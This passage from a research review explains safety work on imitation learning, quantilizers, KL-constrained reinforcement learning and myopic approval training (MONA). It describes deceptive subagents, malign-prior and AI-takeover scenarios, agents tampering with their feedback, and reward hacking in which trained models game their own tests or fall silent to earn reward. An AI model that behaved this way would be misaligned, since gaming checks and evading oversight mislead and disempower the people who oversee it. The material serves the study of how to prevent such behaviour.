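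Cohen and Hutter also reply that the subagent couldn't protect itself. Some part of the network must compute what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to pass on the result, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or put its part of the network to better use. Even a superintelligent subagent couldn't prevent this, because it can avoid a bad prediction only by approving the right answer, and that gives it no control over how training adjusts its many parameters.

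Cohen and Hutter expect a subagent's ability to scheme to fade during training, even if the subagent shares parameters with the part of the model that imitates people. The concern is that training then couldn't remove one without damaging the other. They compare this to a network trained to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its trainers stop giving it recordings, it gradually loses the ability to recognise artists as its parameters adapt to pictures.

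They admit that this isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. Training may also leave a useless part of the network in place if it doesn't make the predictions worse. Their doubts about the subagent's beliefs look weaker for language models, whose training text includes many explanations of how developers train and deploy them. A subagent could find the facts it needed there, although knowing them wouldn't give it a reason to act on them. The o3 versions that adopted whatever style they believed their grader preferred were acting on beliefs about their training, but they learned to do so from rewards. On present evidence, deceptive alignment is a more serious worry for reinforcement learning than for imitation.

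### Strange explanations of ordinary data

The remaining two arguments concern predictors that reach a bizarre conclusion about where their data come from. Christiano's 2016 version, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon Argument, is about an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later account of the argument, points out that a short program can simulate a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, for instance, produces very complex patterns from very simple rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and realise that a predictor somewhere is using programs like theirs. They could then produce data that match human behaviour for years, until the predictor relies on them, and switch at a critical moment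 to outputs that serve their own interests.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to guess which world to copy, and which place in it. Christiano suggests the beings would choose at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. But a program could choose directly from the same worlds without simulating any beings, and Cohen and Hutter think such a program would explain the data more simply. If it didn't, they add, we should also suspect that a demon is producing everything we see. Cohen has argued separately that the beings couldn't know which events in their universe the predictor was reading as data, so they couldn't aim their message at it.

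Christiano doubted that choosing directly would be simpler, because a program that does so has to define "important", whereas if a program has simple laws of physics, its inhabitants can work that out. He thought that these inhabitants might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the predictor's total confidence, which he called absurdly high. For an ideal predictor, the dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and it remains unsettled. It matters much less for a real imitator, because Christiano set aside limits on computation, and no neural network could simulate a universe for long enough for intelligent life to evolve.

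Branwen's Character Destiny Argument, from a 2022 short story, does not depend on aliens. An imitator of human writing starts to treat its recent outputs as part of a story about the origin of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as it predicts a human author would, and in the story the AI takes over and wipes out humanity.

Cohen and Hutter see little reason for an imitator to believe it is continuing a text about an AI taking over the world unless someone prompts it to, as happened with ChaosGPT, a program whose maker told it to destroy humanity. Even then, it would be imitating an author who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the AI seized the power grid, but typing that sentence into an internet-connected computer doesn't give the AI control of the grid.

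The reply works for plans that no human could devise, but less well for harm that authors know how to cause, such as breaking into a badly protected computer, if a program directly executes the commands the imitator writes. A model that learns from many authors may also combine knowledge that none of them has alone, as Abreu's simulated experts showed. The premise also has some basis in practice, because developers routinely tell language models that they are AI systems, and much of what these models write therefore already starts like a story about an AI.

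### Power that nobody has had

Grilo (2024) shared a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper on an online forum, where a reader who agreed with its conclusion attacked its central argument. The reader pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they could. The reader thought that some people would certainly choose to rule everyone else, and that imitators were probably safe only because they wouldn't become powerful enough.

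Another reader replied that most people lose interest in gaining more once they have plenty. Someone given \$10 million is more likely to invest it safely than to risk it for a chance at \$10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. The critic agreed about the risks but would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the \$10 trillion without other people's consent, provided they could keep it.

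The criticism weakens only part of the argument. It is still likely that very few people would choose extinction, which would kill their families and friends as well as themselves. But a tyrant who keeps everyone alive would also be a disaster, and the record of human behaviour offers much less protection against that. The recordings come from people who couldn't have taken over, so an imitator can't learn from them which people would have held back if they'd had the power.

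An accurate copy of an ordinary person has ordinary abilities, but a computer could run many copies at high speed. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed recording households of contented people working at a computer, training imitators on what they typed, and running enough fast copies to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was sure that seven billion copies would be enough, since they could watch everybody individually, and thought that 1,000 might be. The people in charge could keep the copies obedient by controlling what they saw and rewarding them at almost no cost. Cohen called this arrangement "a dictator's dream", but thought that this made it easier to control.

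### A faithful copy of an unsafe person

Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, questioned Cohen's proposal at length in the same discussion. His objections separate the question of whether the imitation is accurate from the question of whether the imitated person would behave safely in the imitator's situation. If the person would not, making the imitation more accurate doesn't make it safer.

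Dai thinks building a safe imitation of a person requires much more precision than building a machine of human-level ability. A goal-directed machine can ignore any human quirk that doesn't affect its plans, but an imitator has to learn them all because its designers don't know which ones matter for safety. These include quirks as small as the way a picture brings back a particular memory. Dai therefore expects somebody could build a dangerous goal-directed machine before anyone builds an imitator accurate enough to be safe.

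Cohen replied that a machine trying to take over the world would also have to understand how people think strategically, and would need to model far more of the world than a few households. He expected an imitator's errors to be mostly in harmless quirks, and argued that only an enormous error would lead it to model a human as completely indifferent to human life. This is a good answer to the concern about catastrophe, but it doesn't resolve Dai's worry about which kind of machine would be developed first. Cohen granted that a machine needs less data to do a job such as driving than to imitate a person in every respect.

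The other question is whether even a perfect copy would be dangerous. Dai asked what an imitator would do if it realized it was an imitation, or if it found itself managing thousands of others. It might panic, or develop an ambition to reshape the world, because the real person would have done so too. Cohen suggested asking what the real people do when they face the same observations. He didn't think that copies of well-adjusted people would kill everyone, however strange their circumstances became.

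Dai is less confident in well-adjusted people. He uses the term "human safety problems" for the human counterparts of machine learning failures. A neural network can be reliable on familiar inputs and go badly wrong on unusual ones, and Dai suspects that people also behave sensibly only within a small and poorly understood range of situations. They might leave that range if they suddenly gained more power than their moral development had prepared them for, used a new technology much more addictive than social media, or encountered an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

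One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether the answer depends on saving it first or on identical creatures existing in other copies. Dai doesn't trust human instincts here, because they developed without any such cases. Refusing to switch anything off could waste enormous resources, so it isn't a safe default.

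Another researcher answered that people can reason explicitly as well as act on instinct, and that reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said they sometimes fail together. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such failures in others, and a more capable manipulator could presumably exploit them more effectively.

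Designers could try to have the AI imitate people at their best, in a safe and familiar setting with friends to talk to. Dai has suggested something similar, an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people living in such conditions. But people who have never been in a crisis may judge it less well than people who are in one. Designers could also have the imitator ask its demonstrator for help when it is unsure, as in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022). In an unfamiliar situation, however, the demonstrator may not know what to do either.

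## What has been proved about imitation and limited optimisation

Researchers have proved limits on how fast an imitator's small errors build up and on how much a search for high scores magnifies a rare mistake, two of the worries raised so far. The proofs apply to idealised learners, and each depends on assumptions that a real system might not meet.

### How copying errors add up

Suppose behavioural cloning trains a driver on recordings of a human who keeps to the middle of the lane. If the clone drifts towards the verge, it enters situations that the recordings barely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage this can do.

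Take a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the clone's action differs from the human's in situations that the human gets into. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{human}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the clone meets only situations that the human also reaches, so the chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake its error rate could be anything, so the proof assumes the maximum loss on all $T$ steps.

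With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which is every step of the task. All 100 steps go wrong only if the errors are concentrated on the first step, because a 1% average over 100 steps then means a certain mistake there. If the errors are spread evenly, the clone makes at least one mistake in 63% of attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). If one mistake ruins every later step, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. A clone that recovered immediately from each mistake would get only one step wrong on average. Length matters most when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, if one mistake ruins every later step, about 5 steps out of 100 go wrong on average, but 19 out of 200.

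*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses the problem by letting the learner make mistakes during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the learner acts under its current policy while the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the correct action. The designers add these corrections to the original recordings, retrain the policy on all the data, and repeat. The clone then has examples of how to steer back when it drifts towards the verge.

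How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Let $\mu$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $\mu T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The proof adds up the damage from each action separately, as if the expert had taken over after it. In the 100-step example, if $\mu$ is 1, the expected extra cost is at most 1. If a single action can wreck the whole task, $\mu$ is 100 and the bound rises to 100. DAgger therefore helps with recoverable mistakes, such as drifting out of lane, but not with irreversible ones, such as driving off a cliff. *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt, 2022) later proved that if the learner's set of possible policies includes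 the expert's, and the loss function is suitable, DAgger's total excess loss stays below a constant however many rounds of training it goes through.

DAgger needs an expert who will label situations on request, which is often expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether plain cloning really is so much worse. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and follows one rule throughout the task. They also assumed that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. If the total reward for the task lies between 0 and $R$, a clone trained on $n$ recordings falls short of the expert by at most

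$$\frac{R \ln |\Pi|}{n}$$

up to a constant factor. The length of the task doesn't appear.

The proof relies on the usual loss function for behavioural cloning. Summed over a recording, this loss measures how well the policy predicts the whole recording. Minimising it limits the chance that a run departs from the expert's at any point, however long the run is, and a run that departs loses at most $R$. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, the limit on that chance, $\ln|\Pi|/n$, is about 1.4%. On a 100-step task worth one point per step, this limits the clone's expected loss to about 1.4 points. The older analysis multiplies by the number of steps a second time and gives a limit of 138 points, which is more than the 100 available.

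Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, because it assumes a known error rate per step, whereas the newer result assumes a given number of recordings. Foster and colleagues also proved that DAgger can't beat this kind of cloning without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between clone and expert.

The assumptions exclude much of what makes imitating people hard. People vary what they do, and Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, the damage can again grow with the square of the length of the task, unless mistakes are recoverable. The robot that stacks blocks slowly also violates the assumption that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, since none of its policies can do what the human does. Foster and colleagues think cloning is probably unstable in practice and interactive training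 probably does help, for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

### Sampling from the better human actions

A clone that copies a person well is still only as good as that person. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do better without searching for the best action. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by a score, which can be a utility function or an overseer's predicted rating, and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. A quantilizer with $q=1$ imitates the human exactly, and one with $q$ close to 0 is nearly a maximiser.

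Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be any measure of harm that is never negative. Taylor proved that

$$E_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c]$$

so the quantilizer causes at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of the human-like distribution. The proof takes one line. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ means dividing the probability of each surviving action by $q$, so $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. If a human would do something disastrous one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ does it at most one time in 10,000.

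This protection holds even if nobody knows what the harm is and the score is badly wrong. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, was almost certain to pick a deceptive action if one action in a million was deceptive and it considered ten million. A 1% quantilizer facing the same actions has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a deceptive one in each decision, even if Hugh rates them all above every honest action. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this protection against every possible harm achieves a higher expected score. The protection is equivalent to capping each action's probability at $\gamma(a)/q$, and an agent maximises its expected score under that cap by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

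The cap applies to brilliant actions too. A 1% quantilizer of human moves would play Move 37, a one-in-10,000 move for a human, at most 1% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason. It argues that they hold back all of an agent's planning, and that the added safety probably isn't worth the lost performance.

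Quantilizing repeated choices separately greatly weakens the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and a human makes each of them 1% of the time, independently. The human causes the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks whole plans with $q=1\%$ keeps the risk at or below one in 10,000. But if it quantilizes each choice separately, it can make all three with certainty, which makes the disaster certain. In general, quantilizing $m$ choices separately can multiply the risk by up to $(1/q)^m$.

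Correlation between agents causes the same problem. If 1,000 human traders each have a 10% chance of selling a certain share this minute, their decisions mostly offset other people's. A thousand copies of a quantilizer with $q=10\%$ and the same score may all sell at once, which the humans would essentially never do, even though each copy stays within its limit.

Designers can quantilize whole plans instead, but they need a trustworthy distribution over long plans and a way to search it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for tasks with many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a sum of penalties for individual steps, so it accounts for the three-choice disaster only if the description of each situation records the earlier choices.

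Even for a single choice, the guarantee covers harm but not lost benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the designer's true objective into a part that the score captures and a hidden part that the human respects on average. If the hidden part can only lower performance, and reduces the human's performance by $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. For example, if half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and half do 1,000 units of hidden harm, a random ordinary action breaks even on average. But a quantilizer with $q=1/2$ does 1,000 units of harm every time if its score happens to favour the harmful half. Taylor's inequality still holds, because average harm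 has only doubled from 500 to 1,000, but the quantilizer no longer takes the beneficial actions that offset the harm.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three, because the maximisers exploited the scores. A quantilizer did much better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

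*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is safe as long as you don't look for the most extreme apple. It then asks where a trusted heap would come from. In practice the base distribution would be a learned imitation of people, so the imitation might still give some probability to a harm that those people would never cause.

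### An imitator that asks for help

The results on cloning assume that the task restarts. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. An agent that has only one car, or that emails real clients, can't start again. Their imitator learns while it acts in a world that never resets, and it hands the decision to the human when it is unsure.

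It begins with a list of candidate models of the human, which can be infinite, and a starting probability for each. Every time the human acts, it updates these probabilities. It then draws up a shortlist of models to take seriously. A model qualifies if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator takes action $a$ with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it:

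$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{shortlist}} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{im}}(a)$$

If the models' probabilities differ, these minimums add up to less than 1. The remainder, $\theta$, is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

The earlier copycat didn't know the door code, so it typed a guess. This imitator would ask instead. If $\alpha$ is small enough, its shortlist has 10,000 models of the user, one for each four-digit code, and each model rules out every code but its own. The minimum probability across the models is therefore zero for every code. Once the imitator has watched the user type the code, only one model remains on the shortlist, and the imitator can open the door unaided.

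Let $w$ be the starting probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, the minimum can't exceed the human's own probability:

$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a) \le \pi_{\text{human}}(a)$$

If the human would never take an action in some situation, neither does the imitator.

An imitator that always asked would satisfy this too, so the other half of the result limits the requests. With $|A|$ possible actions,

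$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. The idea of the proof is that when shortlisted models disagree, some of them are wrong, and the human's answers count against those. A wrong model can make only a limited number of errors before it drops off the list.

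Another theorem covers whole sequences of events. If a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world responds to actions the same way regardless of who chose them. The bound on the event's probability is weak, because it improves only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so making the event a thousand times rarer hardly changes it. The bound is most useful for events the human would never cause, because for those it is zero.

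Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $10^{50}$. The proof therefore shows that requests eventually become rare, but gives no useful estimate of when.

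The theorems also assume that the true model of the human is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of $w$, the starting probability of the true model, even though nobody knows which model that is. The human must also be available, possibly forever, and give good answers.

### When a limit on divergence fails

Designers who want better-than-human performance can use reinforcement learning to improve an imitator while limiting how far it departs from its original behaviour. Language model developers have commonly imposed this limit by penalising KL divergence from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the limit can fail when the base model is a learned predictor of a trusted human.

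Write $\pi$ for the trained policy, $\beta$ for the base model and $\tau$ for the human. The limit is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \le b$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Making an action with base probability $p$ certain takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats, so a one-in-a-million action takes 13.8 nats.

This direction of the KL divergence is sensible because the penalty is infinite if $\pi$ does anything to which $\beta$ gives zero probability. Limits on total variation distance, another common measure, are worse, because an agent allowed a distance of 1% can put 1% probability on a catastrophe that a perfect copy of the human would never cause. But a KL limit is still much looser than a quantilizer's cap. A 1% quantilizer is never more than $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it can raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. An agent restricted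 only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise the same probability to about 38%.

The deeper problem is that the imitator $\beta$ differs from the human $\tau$. Training makes $D(\tau \,\|\, \beta)$ small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever the human is likely to do, but it can also give some probability to actions the human would never take. Suppose the human never presses a certain button, and the imitator, trained on limited data, gives pressing it a probability of 1%. A policy identical to the imitator also presses it 1% of the time, and has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human.

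One per cent may sound tolerable. The main theorem shows how much an agent can make of such leftovers. It assumes an ideal predictor that considers every computable model of the human and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for $x$, let $U$ be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. Once $E$ happens, then for any target $v$ below the best achievable utility, there is a policy that exceeds $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, satisfies

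$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \le K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\beta(h)) + d$$

Here $\beta(h)$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole history so far, and $d$ is a small constant that covers the code for a planning routine.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair every model of the human with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then does whatever maximises $U$. The twin's program is longer by the number of bits on the right-hand side of the inequality. Since $E$ has never happened, recordings of the human fit a model and its twin equally well, so the predictor must keep giving the twin some weight. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the twins keep about a billionth of the total weight. Sampling from the imitator will almost certainly never produce a twin's behaviour. A reinforcement learner that looks for high reward can find that behaviour, incur the 30-bit penalty once,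 and maximise reward for the rest of its lifetime.

The twins are a precise version of Krueger's worry about planners that look the same in every recording. The damage is worse here because the agent is searching for the difference.

More recordings help very little. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises $K(E)$, but the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that aren't in their enormous datasets.

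The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. They built the policy so that its total divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats in a conversation, instead of using the usual penalty per token.

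With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a reward of 0.5 because they counted as neutral. Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came at the start, because once a few turns had been empty, the base model itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in more replies and so increased the reward. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85%.

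A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged from the humans by much more than its budget, even though it stayed within budget relative to the base model. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty turns, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could miss this.

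The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that searching for reward can push an imitator into simple behaviour that no human showed, but it doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward always has a short description. The theorem depends on that second claim to show that the result would be a disaster rather than an awkward silence.

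### Avoiding what the human might never do

The proposed remedy replaces the base model with the imitator that asks for help. Call it $\beta_\alpha$. Its probabilities never exceed the human's as long as the true model is on the shortlist, so dividing by them can only raise the penalty:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta_\alpha) \ge D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Any policy within $b$ nats of $\beta_\alpha$ is therefore within $b$ nats of the actual human. Cohen and colleagues describe the old rule as "don't do anything I wouldn't do" and the new one as "don't do anything I mightn't do". If any plausible model assigns zero probability to the human pressing the button, the agent can't press it. The agent therefore can't take an action that the original model rules out, even if the twins assign it a high probability.

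In an unfamiliar situation the models may rule out everything, so no policy satisfies the limit. The agent must then decline to act and, if possible, ask. The rule also bars strange but harmless plans. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance decently above human level but far from the best possible.

The larger obstacle is computation. An ordinary language model makes one prediction per token, whereas this imitator would have to keep a probability for every program that might describe the human, update them all after each observation, and compare the predictions of every shortlisted program before each action. Considering only fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many. A developer could instead train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in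 the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible explanations of the data. Networks trained on the same recordings might all omit the same explanation.

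## Experiments that reward approval of actions instead of outcomes

Developers could train an approval-directed agent by reinforcement learning, using the overseer's approval of each action as the reward for that action alone. This is myopic optimisation, because it never credits an action with later rewards. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents much harder to train and hardly any safer, while Rohin Shah defended the method. They disagreed about whether an overseer can give useful approval without predicting each action's consequences. If the overseer can't, approving actions may bring back the goals that Christiano's design leaves out.

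### Whether approval brings the goals back

Ngo first objected that approval training requires more work from the overseer. To train a Go program on results, people only have to recognise a win, and the learning algorithm determines which moves led to it. To train it on approval, they have to know how good each move is, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. The same problem arises when an AI assistant sends an email. A trainer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait and reward the assistant when a good reply arrives, but an overseer who approves single actions has to judge the email straight away.

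Ngo also showed how to turn any set of approval scores into ordinary rewards. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The converted reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the overseer scores one action 8 and another 6. The best next step would score 5 after the first action and 4 after the second. The converted rewards are $8 - 4.5 = 3.5$ and $6 - 3.6 = 2.4$. An agent with ordinary training adds the discounted value of the next step, 4.5 or 3.6, which brings the totals back to 8 and 6. It therefore prefers the same actions as the myopic agent.

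Ngo concluded that myopic training can't be what makes an agent safe, because any myopic training scheme can be converted into a far-sighted one with the same best behaviour. He limited this claim to agents that can't interfere with their own training. Turner replied that the conversion also works for random scores, and nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to seek power. He thought the danger depends on how the overseer decides the scores.

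In Ngo's berry example, a simple reward function gives an agent a point for every berry it collects. A capable agent then has a reason to acquire land and machinery, and to stop anyone from switching it off, because these lead to more berries. An overseer who instead approves of actions to the extent that he expects them to lead to more berries will approve of the same power-seeking if his predictions are right. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo replied that someone handing out rewards could also punish the attempt, if they noticed it.

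Shah mainly argued that a small error in a reward function can encourage a catastrophe, whereas a small error in approval probably won't, because each step has to look good to a person. He mentioned a well-known program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles collecting points, which nobody watching would have approved of. Turner added that a dangerous long-term plan would need many separate approvals that happened to fit together. Ngo didn't accept that the approvals were separate, because the overseer judges every step by the same expected result.

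Ngo illustrated his point with an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book, which will sell well but contain pro-AI propaganda. The predicted text influences him, and he approves the paragraph. An overseer who predicts well enough to train a very capable agent can be misled in this way. Ngo argued that if the overseer can't predict the text in enough detail to be influenced by it, he also can't approve useful plans that depend on details, such as which nuts and bolts a rocket will need in several months' time.

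By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people can judge actions without estimating their consequences, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and he expected overseers with AI assistance to be more capable than the agents they train. Ngo thought people would fall back on predicting outcomes when tasks were novel and difficult. Both accepted that myopic training may well produce an agent that plans far ahead. Experiments with small models can test whether flawed feedback does less damage when training is myopic, but not how people would judge a superhuman plan.

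### An early test with tampering

In the same year, Uesato and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Ngo, tried approval-based training with decoupled approval. In this method the agent carries out one action and receives a rating for another, so tampering with the feedback doesn't favour the action that caused it. They tested it in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world for studying agents that can tamper with their feedback. Agents with standard training learned to tamper, while those trained with decoupled approval didn't and still did their tasks well. The program that supplied the approval took no account of tampering, so disapproval of tampering can't explain why these agents avoided it.

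The team also built a version on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. This version rated some actions more often than others, and without a correction for that imbalance, it tampered despite the decoupling.

These experiments did not answer Ngo's question, because they gave the agents accurate approval. The program that stood in for the overseer had enough information about the simulated world to approve the actions that were best in the long run.

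### How MONA changes the training objective

The most thorough experiments on approval-based training so far are in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. It is meant to work even when the overseer can't recognise such strategies.

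At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected later. MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look as far ahead as he likes and can ask the agent to explain itself, but he must not base his estimate on what actually happens after the action.

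The central theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its choice, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Under ordinary training, the agent's action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and so on up to the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval for that action. It doesn't maximise later rewards when it chooses, so no chain through a later situation leads to a reward it is maximising.

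The proof is only a few lines long because its main assumption is built into the diagram, which has no arrow from later events to the approval. This assumption holds only if the overseer follows the rule against using real consequences. Even under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer now, for example by making a bad action look promising.

*MONA* also compares the method with imitation. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that a human expert would earn if he took over afterwards. An agent that optimises this approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert in every situation, whereas a perfect copy of the expert would only match him. The agent can do better because it picks the action with the best prospects, which the expert may not have thought of.

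If the approval instead equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA learns that policy. Ngo's argument applies in this case. When the reward function contains a loophole, the best possible policy exploits it, and an overseer who predicted rewards perfectly would approve of each step towards exploiting it. MONA is safer than ordinary training only if the overseer fails to foresee the loophole, or foresees it and objects.

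### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar's team built three small settings in which ordinary training was likely to go wrong. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

The first setting represents a developer who relies on an AI to help check its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a correct solution, and then wrote the solution. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the solution was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for long code. The team trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

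The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the solution, so ordinary training strongly favoured worse tests if they led to a better-scoring solution. Suppose thorough tests score 1 and lead to a solution that scores 0.7, while weak tests score 0.9 and lead to a solution that scores 1. Under ordinary training, the total reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ for the thorough tests and $0.1 \times 0.9 + 1 = 1.09$ for the weak ones, so the weak tests are favoured. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the tests' own score, so it favours the thorough tests.

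The models behaved as this calculation suggests. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and a solution that returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote solutions that returned the same value for every input. The MONA model sorted the list. Ordinary training earned the higher measured reward, but MONA's solutions did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

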